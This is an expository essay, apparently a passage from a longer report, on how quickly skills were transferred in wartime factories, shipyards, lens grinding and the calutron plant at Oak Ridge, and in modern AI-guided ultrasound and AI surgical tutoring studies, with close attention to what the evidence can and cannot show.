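Shipyard data cannot show directly whether knowledge was in the workers or the yard, because nobody replaced all the workers and kept everything else the same. A car factory came close to this. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses a year of records from a major carmaker's assembly plant, covering about 190,000 cars and several hundred operations on each. The plant had just introduced a redesigned car, a rearranged line and a new system of working in teams. Its equipment then stayed the same all year, which mostly avoids the problem Thompson found at Calship.

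Levitt and colleagues counted defects instead of hours because the speed of the line depended on demand. In mid-August the average car had about 70 defects during assembly. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. Each doubling of cumulative output cut defects by about 19 per cent. Defects fell fastest in the first weeks because cumulative output grew a hundredfold in that time. The carmaker's own inspectors, who checked 15 to 20 finished cars a day, also recorded a fall of about 70 per cent over the first eight to ten weeks, so the improvement was not a result of workers reporting fewer problems.

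The plant added a second shift seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent the week before watching the first shift at their future stations. From the start, they made slightly fewer defects per car than the first shift, and over the year their rate was about 5 to 10 per cent lower. If only the first shift's workers had held the skill, the newcomers should have started with about 70 defects a car.

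Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of what the plant had learned was in its equipment and organization. Several other findings support this. The stations that produced the most defects on one shift tended to produce the most on the other, though the workers were different. Defects were only slightly more common on days with many absences, and cutting absences to the level of the plant's best quarter of days would have lowered defects by about 1 per cent. What workers noticed also led to changes in the line. Each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came round and fixed those they could at reasonable cost.

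Levitt and colleagues mention in a footnote that the first shift may have passed on everything it knew in that single week of watching. They thought this unlikely, because the knowledge had taken months to build up and the second shift did better than the first. They do not report whether the newcomers had built cars before, and a person who already knew how to fit a door would need much less than a week. Either way, the newcomers were ready quickly, whereas some of TSMC's American trainees watched for a year or more in Tainan and complained that they had hardly learned to solve problems. An assembly-line worker does a few short tasks on a line whose problems other people have already fixed, while a chip engineer is expected to help fix them.

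New workers on an established product needed almost no time to match the old ones, but even experienced workers had to find the faults in a new product afresh. Seventeen weeks into the year the plant began making a second version of the car, with the same workers on both shifts. Defects on it started well above those on the first version and took four weeks to fall to the same level. The plant introduced a third version thirteen weeks later, which still had about 16 defects a car in the last twelve weeks of the year, compared with about 8 for the other two. Launching the third version also raised defects on the first by nearly 30 per cent for a while, probably because the people who solved problems were busy with the new one.

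Levitt and colleagues also estimated that experience was forgotten at about 3 to 7 per cent a week. Over a 45-week year, that would leave only 3 to 20 per cent of the original experience if nothing replaced it. This is far faster than the forgetting Thompson found in the shipyards, but it is weak evidence because a model without forgetting fit the data almost as well. Defects were higher on Mondays than on other days, which would be expected if workers got rusty over the weekend, though there may be other reasons.

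### Aircraft plants with no room to spare

The government also gave more orders to factories that were already productive. Those factories then had both higher total output and higher productivity, so a learning curve makes it look as though the output caused the productivity. Thompson mentions that the Maritime Commission favoured West Coast yards because of their record. Ilzetzki found the same pattern in records from American aircraft factories, covering 61 plants and 83 models. In an ordinary learning-curve calculation, the production lines that ended up with more experience had already been more productive for the year before.

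To get round this, Ilzetzki looked for changes in orders that were unrelated to how well a particular factory was doing. The military decided how many bombers, fighters or transports to buy according to how the war was going, so he predicted demand for each production line from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. On average, 1 per cent more demand raised output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year. The increase was about the same when he also allowed for floor space.

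For the same rise in demand, gains in output per hour were about 60 per cent larger in plants that were already using their buildings for more of the day at the start of the war. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". The busy plants could not simply add shifts, so managers changed how they worked. These plants were more likely to switch from building each aircraft individually to assembling standard parts along a line, and within six months they sent about 10 per cent of their hours of work to other plants. They were also better at keeping absences down. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024), the version in the *American Economic Review*, reports the same pattern.

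The busiest plants were not chosen at random, and they were older on average. Age probably does not explain the difference between busy and less busy plants, because allowing for it made the difference slightly larger. When Ilzetzki allowed for a plant's current output, its past output had only a short-lived effect on productivity. He did not treat this as a rejection of learning by doing, because current and past output move closely together.

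His finding makes it harder to treat a learning rate as a property of a task or of the people doing it. Two factories with similar workers building the same aircraft could improve at different rates because one had more urgent orders. The Liberty yards were under similar pressure, so their learning rates would probably overstate how quickly a yard with less urgent orders would improve.

### What a fitted curve can say about time

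Predicting a date from a learning curve also requires knowing how fast a yard can build ships. Calship laid its twenty-first keel in January 1942 and delivered its first ship in late February, so what the crews learned from finishing that ship came too late to use when starting the next twenty. Building many ships at once moves a yard along the curve quickly in calendar time, but gives it fewer chances to apply lessons from one ship before starting another.

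The curve cannot give a minimum for labour per ship either, because at any positive learning rate its predicted labour keeps falling towards zero as the number of ships grows. Calship's actual labour per ship reached its lowest point in June 1943 and then rose. The curve also leaves out the building of the yard. Work on the yard began in January 1941, and the first ship left more than thirteen months later. For much of that time the yard was waiting for buildings and cranes, and more skilled welders would not have made them arrive sooner.

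An adviser with perfect foresight could have specified the larger cranes and the prefabrication buildings in January 1941, instead of leaving the yard to add them a year or more later, and could have warned about the welds that cracked. If Thompson's larger claim is right, this advice would have removed much of the recorded fall in labour, because the early ships would have taken less labour to build, though the yard would still have had to obtain the cranes. If more of the fall came from welders and foremen getting better, the advice would have saved less labour. The fitted curve looks the same in both cases, so it cannot show how much the adviser would have helped.

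The record gives an upper limit on the time needed. With the advice available in 1941, a workforce that included many beginners went from the start of yard construction to a finished ship in under fourteen months, and sixteen months later it delivered one built in 31 days. People with better advice and the same materials should have been able to match those times, and nothing in the record suggests they could not have beaten them.

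## Lens grinders and calutron operators: redesigning work so that beginners could do it

The Liberty yards hired beginners while managers were still working out how to build the ship quickly. Makers of military lenses had a different problem in the summer of 1940. Their craft was old and well understood, but too few people had mastered it. American arsenals and navy yards needed 350 more qualified lens grinders. People in the trade thought a beginner needed at least five years of training, so someone who started that summer would not have qualified until about the end of the war.

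The first assignment of Training Within Industry, a service the federal government had set up that August to help war contractors train their staff, was to address the shortage. Many of its specialists were on loan from private companies. Most of what people now repeat about the lens grinders comes from the service itself. For example, *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, a consultancy's case study, follows a report that the service's director, Channing Rice Dooley, gave to the International Labour Organisation in 1946.

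### Fourteen easy operations and a few hard ones

The service's team studied the work and found that making a lens took twenty operations. Only a few needed precision, though employers had assumed that a grinder had to master all twenty. The team proposed teaching newcomers the fourteen easier operations and keeping the existing grinders on the most exacting work. Employers also promoted people who already worked on precision optics, and beginners took over the simpler parts of the job.

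This is job breakdown, the splitting of a skilled trade into small tasks that a beginner can learn quickly. It increases how much each expert can produce. Suppose a share s of the labour in a lens still needs an expert. In the time an expert used to take to make one whole lens, they can now do the hard part of 1/s lenses while beginners do the rest. If all twenty operations took equally long, the six hard ones would be 30 per cent of the work, and each expert could support about 3.3 times as many lenses. If the hard ones took 60 per cent of the hours, the gain would be only about 1.7 times. The number of operations is not enough to tell which figure is nearer, and either gain shrinks if experts spend part of the day teaching.

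An experienced worker then analysed each of the fourteen operations. The team found that a few critical points, which it called key points, decided whether each operation succeeded. The Office of Production Management's *How to Train Production Operators* (1940), a bulletin the service wrote for experienced workers, describes key points as "knacks, special motions, particular timing, or particular ideas". It reminds these workers that they know the key points and do the job without thinking about them, so they have to stop and think before they can teach anybody else.

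Collins's unrecognized knowledge, the things an expert does correctly without realising that they matter, closely resembles the key point. The service had a form to draw out this knowledge, which the Lean Enterprise Institute's *TWI training cards for printing* reproduces. The first column lists the important steps, the parts of an operation that advance the work. The second lists the key points, anything that might determine whether the job succeeds, injure the worker or make the work easier. The third gives the reasons for the key points.

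A sheet for the TEA laser might have listed "connect the capacitor to the top electrode" as a step, "keep the lead short" as the key point, and the lead's inductance as the reason. In 1971 the builders could not have filled in the key point or the reason. The method depends on an expert who can work out, when pressed, what makes the job succeed, as lens grinders apparently could.

### The four steps of Job Instruction

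The 1940 bulletin set out seven steps for training a newcomer. The instructor first does the job at full speed without explanation, to show the newcomer what it should look like. The instructor then gives slower demonstrations, explaining the key points, and another at full speed. Next, the newcomer does the easy parts while the instructor does the hard ones. The newcomer then goes slowly through the whole job, naming each next step, and each key point as it comes up. After two or three complete runs while the instructor watches, the newcomer works alone.

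The service advised instructors to step in at once if a mistake could injure the learner or damage a machine, but to let minor mistakes happen and discuss them afterwards. An instructor who took over too soon or too often would discourage the learner and lengthen the training. Lens makers could probably afford minor mistakes more easily than TSMC could in Tainan, since a spoiled lens presumably cost much less than a spoiled wafer.

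During the war the service reduced the seven steps to four and called the method Job Instruction:

1. **Prepare.** The instructor gets the learner ready to be taught.
2. **Present.** The instructor demonstrates and explains the operation, stressing the key points.
3. **Try out.** The learner does the job while the instructor corrects errors.
4. **Follow up.** The learner works alone, and the instructor checks the work less and less often.

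In *The Roots of Lean*, Huntzinger traces the four steps to Charles Allen, a vocational instructor who trained American shipyard workers in the First World War, when the yards suddenly needed ten times as many workers. Dooley and two of his colleagues already knew Allen's method from that war.

The service warned in the bulletin that a learner needs "some practice or seasoning even after the ideas are understood". Good instruction could still save the time that a beginner would otherwise lose finding out what mattered or unlearning bad habits.

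Teaching also took practice. The service had expected plants to read the bulletin, break down their own skilled jobs and train people. It soon found that stating the steps was not enough and that plants needed someone to teach them how to instruct. At first its staff tried to advise plants one at a time, on everything from machinery to labour disputes, but there were far too many plants, so the service began training supervisors, who would train the workers.

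The service settled on a standard course of ten hours, taught in five two-hour sessions to ten people at a time. An experienced supervisor could therefore learn the basics of instructing in about a day and a half of working time, but apparently not from a pamphlet. Huntzinger gives a final count of 1,005,170 Job Instruction certificates by the end of September 1945, or roughly a hundred thousand classes of ten. The service could expand quickly because each supervisor it trained went on to teach others.

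### Four months, six months or six weeks

Accounts differ on how quickly the new lens grinders learned. According to the manufacturing website AllAboutLean, the War Manpower Commission's *Training within industry report, 1940-45* (1945), the service's final report, described a fall in training time from sixty months to less than four. Some recent writers instead put it at four to six months by the end of 1940 and less than six weeks by 1945.

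Timing explains part of the disagreement. The service began work in August 1940, so nobody could have finished a six-month course under its guidance by that December, and the range of four to six months must have been partly a forecast. The service's pamphlet on the case, *Training within industry. Precision lens grinding* (Office of Production Management, 1941), came out on 15 March 1941. By then the first newcomers could have completed four months and perhaps a little more, and it was much too early to know how they would do over several years.

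The six-week figure may reflect better training, since plants had five years to refine it. It may also describe a smaller job. A beginner who learned all fourteen easier operations would need longer than one who learned two or three at a single bench, and an employer might call either one a lens grinder. If so, all three figures could be correct.

None of them is comparable with the original five years, which was the time needed to master the whole trade. To tell how much the teaching itself contributed, we would need to know how long the fourteen easier operations took to learn under the old system. If they took six months, then limiting newcomers to those operations cut the training from sixty months to six, and better teaching cut it from six to four. If they took two years, better teaching let people learn them six times as fast. The first case seems more likely to me, but only because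 the team described much of the work as simple once somebody looked at it closely.

The old figure is loose too, since an apprentice's five years probably included a great deal of ordinary production work.

An account from outside the service confirms that a few experts could support a very large workforce. The Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia designed and tested optical instruments for the Army. *The manufacture of military optics at the Frankford Arsenal during W.W. II*, published in Optics & Photonics News by someone who joined the arsenal's optical shop early in 1942, reports that the staff grew from 11 people in 1935 to 1,100 at the end of 1943, with several of the original 11 still in charge. The staff could hardly have grown a hundredfold if every newcomer had needed five years to become useful.

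### What other plants reported

The service surveyed the plants that used its courses seven times. Huntzinger reprints the results from the 1945 report, as the percentage of plants reporting an improvement of at least 25 per cent:

| | May 1943 | Sept 1943 | Feb 1944 | Nov 1944 | Apr 1945 | July 1945 | Sept 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher production | 37 | 30 | 62 | 76 | 64 | 63 | 86 |
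| Shorter training | 48 | 69 | 79 | 92 | 96 | 95 | 100 |
| Less scrap | 11 | 11 | 53 | 20 | 61 | 66 | 55 |

These figures are weak evidence. Training Within Industry collected them about its own work, and the plants had chosen to take part, since it had no authority to enter one without the management's cooperation. War production was rising anyway, and long runs of the same product tend to raise output and reduce waste whatever the training. The figure for scrap went from 11 per cent of plants to 53, then down to 20 and up to 61, which suggests that different plants answered each time or that they measured scrap roughly.

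Even taken at face value, the survey supports a more modest claim than the lens case does. In its table, a plant that cut its training time by a quarter counts as a success, whereas training time in the lens case fell from sixty months to four, a cut of 93 per cent.

*The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (2022), by the economists Michela Giorcelli and Nicola Bianchi, covers all 11,575 American firms that applied for the training. It compares firms that received the training with those that did not, and finds that the training improved firms' performance for years afterwards. This is much better evidence that the courses did some good than the service's survey. But the study measured the performance of whole firms, and the training included courses on improving methods and handling staff as well as Job Instruction, so a planner cannot use the results to estimate how many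 months a trainee would save.

### Two hundred experts before the first beginner

The Wright company's new aircraft engine factory at Lockland, Ohio, needed preparation before short training could work there. Early in 1940 Wright contracted to deliver 1,000 engines of an advanced design every month, and it decided to build the factory to make them. The Office of Production Management's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* describes the preparations in 1941. The factory needed 10,000 employees, and most machining had to be accurate to two ten-thousandths of an inch. Wright could not hire enough craftsmen, so it split their jobs into single operations, as it had at its main plant in Paterson, New Jersey.

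A beginner spent one week on drawings, arithmetic and measuring instruments, then three weeks learning one machine. The company's school used rejected engine parts for practice, so mistakes didn't spoil anything valuable. The beginner then worked in the factory beside an experienced operator for six to eight weeks. In all, training a high-school graduate to operate one machine took ten to twelve weeks.

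Wright first brought in more than 200 supervisors and other key men from its existing factories early in 1941. It picked 30 of its best machinists who could teach and trained them as instructors. It chose another 100 people from an earlier three-month course to lead small teams. It also sent 15 young men from the foundry to Paterson for eight weeks to learn to make cores, the shapes that form the hollow parts of a casting. They came back to teach others, whom the company expected to work at about half the normal efficiency after four weeks.

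The number of teaching places also limited how fast the company could staff the factory. The schools were to supply 100 machine operators a week, and the company needed 5,200, which would take a year. It hoped to reach full capacity in January 1942, about seven months after production began, but by then the schools would have supplied only about 3,000. Cutting a week from the course would have brought each operator to the factory a week sooner, but the last would still have arrived almost a year after the first unless the schools also took in more people.

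The pamphlet describes a plan that was still under way, so it gives no evidence of how good the engines were. In 1943 a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman found that the Lockland plant had been passing defective engines. The committee mainly criticized the plant's inspections, so it is hard to say whether hurried training contributed.

### School-leavers at the control panels

The calutrons at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium for the atomic bomb. They were harder to staff than an engine factory because nobody had ever run them in large numbers. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, had developed the machines. According to *Both construction and operations continue to increase*, an article in Y-12's history series, everyone who had operated one at Berkeley had a doctorate in physics or a master's degree in engineering.

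Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran Y-12, could not hire enough people and began to recruit young women straight from high school. Robert Livingston, who had come to the company from Berkeley, recalled arguments about who should operate the panels. He called it "more or less an act of faith" that the company would find anybody who could.

The recruits went to training classes. Gladys Owens, one of them, remembered a man telling her class that he could explain how to do the work but not what it was. The Y-12 history does not give the length of the classes. According to the history, the building that housed the pilot machines opened in March 1943, and an engineer who led the start-up of several production buildings remembered one of them starting in March 1944. So anybody who learned on the pilot machines in time for that start-up had at most a year to train, and probably much less.

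Engineers had also made the work simpler. Operators turned the knobs their instructors had specified until the meters showed a set reading. George Banic, who worked at the plant for years, recalled that staff altered the meters so that this reading stayed the same even when the material going into the machines changed. A few engineers could make that adjustment once, so thousands of operators did not have to learn about it.

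Running a panel well still took skill. In *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"*, an oral history, Rockwell (2007), an engineer who had worked on the project, calls it complicated and tricky. Scientists sometimes tried to improve a setting and made it worse, and the operator had to correct it. He compared the women to a country boy who knows no engineering but can tune an old car by touch. The operators did not know what the machine was for, but they had gained a tacit feel for its controls through practice.

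After training, operators came to look after more panels each, perhaps partly because the machines had become steadier. Chris Keim, another Y-12 veteran, noticed the empty chairs in a well-known wartime photograph of the control room. He said that a few months earlier every panel would have had its own operator, but by then one woman could look after two, three or even four.

The best-known story about the operators comes from *The Road to Trinity* (1987), the memoir of Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer in charge of the project's plants. Nichols told Lawrence that the young operators were producing more than Lawrence's scientists, the two men agreed to a production race, and the operators won. Nichols thought the scientists lost because they could not resist investigating every small movement of the dials.

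Nichols, who had taken the operators' side in the race, published the story more than forty years later. Rockwell's recollection supports his, but memories that old can be wrong in detail, and the plant's historian corrected Rockwell on where the control panels had stood. Still, the result is easy to believe. At Berkeley, the scientists' job was to find out how the machines behaved, so they needed to investigate small movements. At Y-12 the same habit slowed production. The scientists' degrees had been necessary for developing the machine, but the contest compared people at keeping it steady, which was a different task.

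The operators also had a lot of support. People who had run the machines at Berkeley took the lead at first, until there were more calutrons than experienced operators. Engineers such as Ken Bernander, who led the start-up of three of the plant's buildings, moved from one building to the next as each was ready. Maintenance crews looked after the equipment, and supervisors watched over the control rooms, although Livingston thought the women needed rather little supervision. Rockwell put the plant's peak workforce at 22,000. Operators could keep a calutron within its normal range without knowing what it was for, but somebody else had to know what to do when it left that range.

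### When nobody has done the job before

The lens grinders' short training relied on people who had spent five years or more learning the trade. Without them, an employer could have trained beginners in fourteen operations within months and still not made a finished precision lens.

Once a few experts exist, a shortage of them need not cause a very long delay. At Wright's foundry, for example, if each coremaker had trained one other person every four weeks, the original 15 would have become 30, then 60, and 960 after six rounds, or 24 weeks. Starting from a single expert instead of 15 would have added about four rounds, or 16 weeks. Both figures are probably too low, because a worker with four weeks' experience would make a poor teacher. But the first expert matters far more than the next fourteen, because the doubling cannot begin without one.

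At Y-12 the first experts were scientists who had learned by running experimental machines. The time it took to staff the control rooms included their trial and error, the work of turning what they had learned into a set of knobs and a target reading, and finally the beginners' classes. The plant saved time by using the pilot building for experiments and training at once.

A superhuman adviser might shorten those earlier stages. The lens team's success is encouraging because its members were training specialists, and they noticed that much of the work the trade considered difficult was easy. An outsider who is good at analysing work can see how to divide a job without being able to do it. But the team had grinders to study. For a process that nobody had carried out, the adviser would have to predict which steps would be hard and what their key points would be.

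The adviser would also have to find a way to get the hard steps done. It could design machines to do them, if someone could build the machines in time, or it could look for people with a closely related skill, which is roughly what happened with the calutrons. Lawrence had based the calutron on the cyclotron, a research machine he had invented about ten years earlier, so his staff already had years of practice on a similar machine.

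## Ultrasound scans by beginners under machine guidance

The calutron operators at Oak Ridge aimed for one fixed meter reading. A nurse taking an ultrasound picture of a heart has no such target, because every patient's ribs, lungs and heart lie a little differently. Software can now provide one by analysing the picture as the nurse moves the probe and showing on screen how close the picture is to being usable. Unlike a written plan, this guidance changes as the nurse's hand moves, so it might convey some of what a manual leaves out.

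### Finding the heart between the ribs

An ultrasound probe sends sound into the body and uses the echoes to build a picture of a thin slice of whatever lies under it. To examine a heart, the operator holds the probe against a few places on the chest where sound can get past the ribs, then slides, tilts and turns it until the slice cuts the heart in one of the standard planes that cardiologists know how to read. *Artificial Intelligence in Echocardiography*, a review, notes that no two patients are identical in this respect, and that obesity and chronic airway disease often limit the views. A manual can give the starting place for the probe but not the right tilt for a particular patient.

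Much of this skill is somatic, in Collins's terms. Sonographers, the specialists who take these scans, are scarce. Australia has about six per 100,000 people, and some regions have fewer than four, according to *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026).

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Amyloidosis*, another review, describes software that gives the operator turn-by-turn directions during a heart scan. The heart has a complicated shape, so a slice through it contains clues about where the probe is. A program trained on many scans can work out the probe's position from the image and display the movement that should improve the image.

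Lungs offer fewer clues of this kind, and *Artificial intelligence–guided lung ultrasound by nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz, Cheema and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method for them. The operator scans eight zones of the chest. For each zone, the screen shows roughly where to start and a reference picture of what the operator should see. During the scan, a neural network labels each pixel of the current picture as, for example, the lining of the lung or the shadow of a rib. A formula converts the labelled areas into a quality score between 0 and 100 per cent, shown on a meter.

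When the score reaches the threshold for a usable picture and stays there, the software automatically records a clip of four to six seconds. After a minute without success, the operator can save the best clip so far and move on. The operator has to find the right direction by trial, watching whether the score rises or falls. The method is therefore more like the calutron's target reading than a teacher's advice.

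### Half a day of training for a lung scan

Baloescu and colleagues tested the lung software at four clinical sites between July and December 2023. The 176 patients were short of breath and had an average age of 63. Each had two scans, one by a trained health worker using the software and one by a lung ultrasound expert without it. Five other experts, who did not know who had taken each scan, rated 98.3 per cent of the health workers' scans good enough for diagnosis. The share for the lung ultrasound experts' scans differed by 1.7 percentage points, a gap that could be due to chance.

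Four of the 21 operators were physicians with experience of lung ultrasound, and they did 38 of the scans. The rest were nurses, medical assistants, a phlebotomist (someone who draws blood) and a pharmacy technician. Leaving out the physicians makes little difference to the success rate. The overall rate of 98.3 per cent means that three scans failed, and even if the other 17 operators did all three, they succeeded in 135 of 138, or 98 per cent.

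These 17 people attended a half-hour talk and then a four-hour group session, in which each had two and a half hours of supervised practice with the software. They also had to complete full examinations of three people, which mainly checked that they could operate the software. Baloescu and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have made them better than the average novice.

The study had no group of beginners who received the same training but scanned without the software, so it cannot show how much of the success came from the meter and how much from the two and a half hours of practice. The task was also fairly forgiving, since a lung scan explores zones and does not need the exact planes of a heart scan. A panel of experts still had to read the pictures. As with the lens grinders, employers had split a skilled job and given beginners the part they could learn quickly.

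### Heart scans in hospitals and in country towns

The lung software drew on an earlier program for heart scans, Caption Guidance. In 2021 Narang and colleagues reported that eight nurses who had never used ultrasound, after an hour of teaching and nine practice scans each, used the program to take ten standard views of the heart in 240 patients. According to Wright and colleagues' summary, the pictures were good enough to judge the size and function of the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, in more than 95 per cent of patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5 per cent. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorized the software in February 2020 with support from this study, according to DAIC's *JAMA Cardiology Article Shows Effectiveness of AI-Guided Ultrasound Software* (2021).

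Two studies from 2026 produced very different results. In *Artificial intelligence in breaking the learning curve for echocardiography* (Baugh, 2026), nine novices scanned 159 patients after eight hours of training, and expert reviewers found 97.7 per cent of their 954 pictures good enough for diagnosis. In the study by Wright and colleagues, six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers scanned 181 patients in two rural towns and four remote communities in Australia. Of these patients, 72 per cent had a usable set of pictures taken from beside the breastbone, 55 per cent had one taken from near the tip of the heart, and only 45 per cent (81 patients) had both.

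The table compares these two studies with Narang's and with two others, one by Mor-Avi and one by Mears, that Wright and colleagues summarised. The last column mixes different measures, so only large differences mean much.

| Study | Beginners | Training | Patients | Usable pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang | 8 nurses | 1 hour of teaching, 9 practice scans | 240 in- and outpatients | Over 90% for the main questions |
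| Mor-Avi | 6 nurses, 3 junior doctors | 8 hours of lectures, 8 practice scans | 240 at a large hospital | 83–94% for the four main views |
| Mears | 42 neurology staff | A 10-minute introduction | Intensive care (184 scans) | 28–53%, depending on the view |
| Baugh | 9 novices | 8 hours | 159 | 98% of pictures |
| Wright and colleagues | 10 rural health staff | Online lessons, 1 day in person, online mentoring | 181 in rural and remote areas | 72% and 55% for the two sets of views |

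The way of counting cannot explain the gap between Baugh's 97.7 per cent and the 45 per cent that Wright and colleagues got. Baugh counted single pictures, which gives a higher figure than counting whole examinations. But if each of a patient's six pictures had a 97.7 per cent chance of success independently of the others, all six would succeed in about 87 per cent of patients. Wright and colleagues required only half the pictures in each set to be usable.

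The software is not an obvious explanation either, because the Australian staff used a program from the same company as Narang's nurses. Wright and colleagues suggest that training is harder outside a cardiology department, with no sonographers nearby to ask, and that the patients were a more typical mix than those in earlier studies. The staff's images were worse in patients with high blood pressure, and the views near the tip of the heart were worse in larger patients. Mears's low figures may be partly due to the patients as well as the ten-minute introduction, since *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* lists patients on ventilators among the difficult cases for guided scanning.

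The Australian study is probably the better guide to what happens when an ordinary clinic buys the equipment. Wright and colleagues concluded that the software was suitable for occasional use when no sonographer was available, but not for routine scanning by beginners. They thought it might also be used to decide which patients needed a full examination.

### Whether the operators learned to scan

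Operators in these studies used the software during the scans that were evaluated, so the results show what a beginner and a program can do together but not how much the beginner learned. That may not matter to a clinic that always has a working device, but it matters when the program cannot help. Wright and colleagues noted that current programs do not guide Doppler imaging, which measures blood flow. An operator who has only followed directions would have little skill to rely on.

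There is weak evidence that guided beginners improve with practice. In the Australian study, the odds that a scan was complete were 2.86 times as high from an operator's eleventh scan onwards as in the first ten. If 30 per cent of early scans were complete, for example, about 55 per cent of later ones would be. But the two doctors did 110 of the 181 scans, so the people with the most practice were largely those with the most medical training. When Wright and colleagues allowed for differences between individual operators, the number of scans no longer had a detectable effect, which may mean that the better operators did more scans.

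*Decentralized community-based hub-intermediary-spoke model for rapid cardiac ultrasound triage* describes a community screening project in which four novice sonographers performed the scans and an AI program analysed the images. The novices had four weeks of training and kept improving with practice. They captured all three required views within ten minutes in 88.0 per cent of their first 400 or so examinations and in 92.2 per cent of later ones. The average examination shortened from 11 minutes to about 8. Because the success rate was already high, practice mainly made them faster.

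Machine guidance can be useful because beginners don't have to learn the whole skill. Wright and colleagues describe a screening method for rheumatic heart disease that relies on trained nurses and community health workers, who take their expertise with them when they move to another post. If guidance cut the training of each replacement to a day, the clinic would lose much less when someone left. Comparing that day with a sonographer's full training would exaggerate the time saved, though, because a sonographer learns to do much more.

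### Coaching surgeons on a simulator

Surgical simulators are better for testing whether the benefits of coaching last after it stops, because researchers can turn the coach off and give the student a new task. The Neurosurgical Simulation and Artificial Intelligence Learning Centre at McGill University in Montreal has run several randomized trials on a virtual-reality simulator with handles that provide a sense of touch. Medical students use a suction tool in one hand and forceps in the other to remove a simulated brain tumour while causing as little bleeding and damage as possible.

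*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which 70 students each did five practice operations of five minutes, then a longer, more realistic one. Between practice operations, one group received recorded feedback chosen by an AI tutor, another received advice from a senior trainee surgeon watching remotely, and a third received no feedback. An algorithm scored every operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). All three groups started near −0.57. By the fifth practice operation, the AI-tutored group had reached 0.14, while the group with human instructors was at −0.62 and the group without feedback was at −0.56. The AI-tutored group also scored about half a point higher on the realistic operation.

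Half a point is a large difference on that scale, but the score favoured the tutor, because the same research centre had built both and the score included measurements that the tutor taught and the human instructors did not know about. Surgeons who rated videos of the realistic operation on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had taught whom, gave the AI group 4.63, the human-taught group 4.40 and the untaught group 3.86. Differences of that size between groups of 23 or 24 students could be due to chance. The tutor seems to have been about as good as a remote instructor, and it saved about 53 hours of the instructors' time.

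The tutor's coaching changed more than the skills it targeted, and some of the changes were unhelpful. It coached students on four measurements, which a program had picked from 270 because they best separated experts from novices. Three concerned how students handled the forceps and held the two tools together, and the fourth was bleeding. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) re-examined the recordings and found 52 other measurements that had changed in the tutored students but not in the untutored ones. Tutored students removed less healthy tissue, matching experienced surgeons. But they moved their main hand much more slowly than untutored students, and their rate of tumour removal was lower by about a third of the surgeons' average rate.

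Testing 180 measurements without correcting for the number of tests would produce about nine false positives by chance, so some of the 52 are probably spurious, though not most. Slowing down may also be a sensible stage for beginners. Surgeons who watched the videos rated the tutored students' economy of movement higher than the untutored students', despite the lower speed. Still, the result shows a risk in choosing what to teach based on what distinguishes experts, because experts keep the forceps steady while working fast, but students told only about steadiness got steadier and slower.

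### When the voice stops

In the second trial, the coach spoke during the operation, which makes this trial the closest of these experiments to guided ultrasound. Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, assigned 97 students to three groups. The first group had an AI that checked their technique five times a second and played a spoken instruction whenever they strayed too far from an expert's level for at least a second. A senior trainee surgeon instructed the second group in person. The third group saw their scores only after each operation. Nobody coached any of the students during the final, realistic operation.

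By the fifth practice operation, the AI-coached students scored 0.33 higher than the human-taught students and 0.27 higher than those who saw only scores, on the same scale from −1 to 1. On the realistic operation, the AI-coached students scored −0.23, the human-taught group −0.26 and the scores-only group −0.34, so the lead over the human-taught group shrank to 0.03. The differences between the groups on the realistic operation were not statistically significant.

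The coached students scored about −0.2 in the last practice operation, and their score hardly changed in the realistic operation, when the voice coaching stopped. They lost their lead because the other groups scored better on the realistic operation than they had in practice. The human-taught group rose from roughly −0.53. The practice scores may have overstated the coached students' skill, since the AI was correcting the same things it was scoring. Or the new task may have suited the skills that human instructors teach, such as planning the whole removal. A sixth practice operation without the voice coaching would have helped to separate these explanations.

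The AI did slightly better in human ratings of the realistic operation. Its students averaged 4.30 out of 7, significantly higher than the scores-only group's 3.47 but similar to the human-taught group's 4.11. The two raters agreed barely more than expected by chance, so these figures are rough.

The students with a human instructor got worse in some ways during practice, pressing harder with the forceps and running a higher risk of injuring tissue. Yilmaz and colleagues think the instructors could not see how much force students were using, whereas the simulator measured it. A machine with the right sensors may therefore detect mistakes that an instructor cannot see and so cannot correct.

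The third trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025), compared the AI tutor alone with human instructors who used its data to tailor their advice. Consultant360, a medical news site, quotes the paper's conclusion that the tailored human instruction led to better performance and skill transfer than the AI tutor did. McGill University's *Study has implications beyond medical education* adds that the trainees learned faster. The AI's measurements were apparently more useful when a person decided what to tell trainees about them. The AI in these trials could play only a handful of fixed instructions, so a more capable one might make that decision as well as the instructors did.

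Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, pooled four studies with 268 participants. Expert ratings were 0.20 points higher with AI tutoring on a seven-point scale. Hanna and colleagues doubt that a gain this small matters in practice and rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Students also found that the AI's instructions took more effort to follow.

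None of these results show how long the gains last. The 2024 trial was a single 90-minute session with no follow-up, and in the 2022 trial the realistic operation came straight after the practice ones. Students might have lost most of their gains by the following month. That would matter less in a factory if workers could keep using the coach.

### What guidance needs before it can guide

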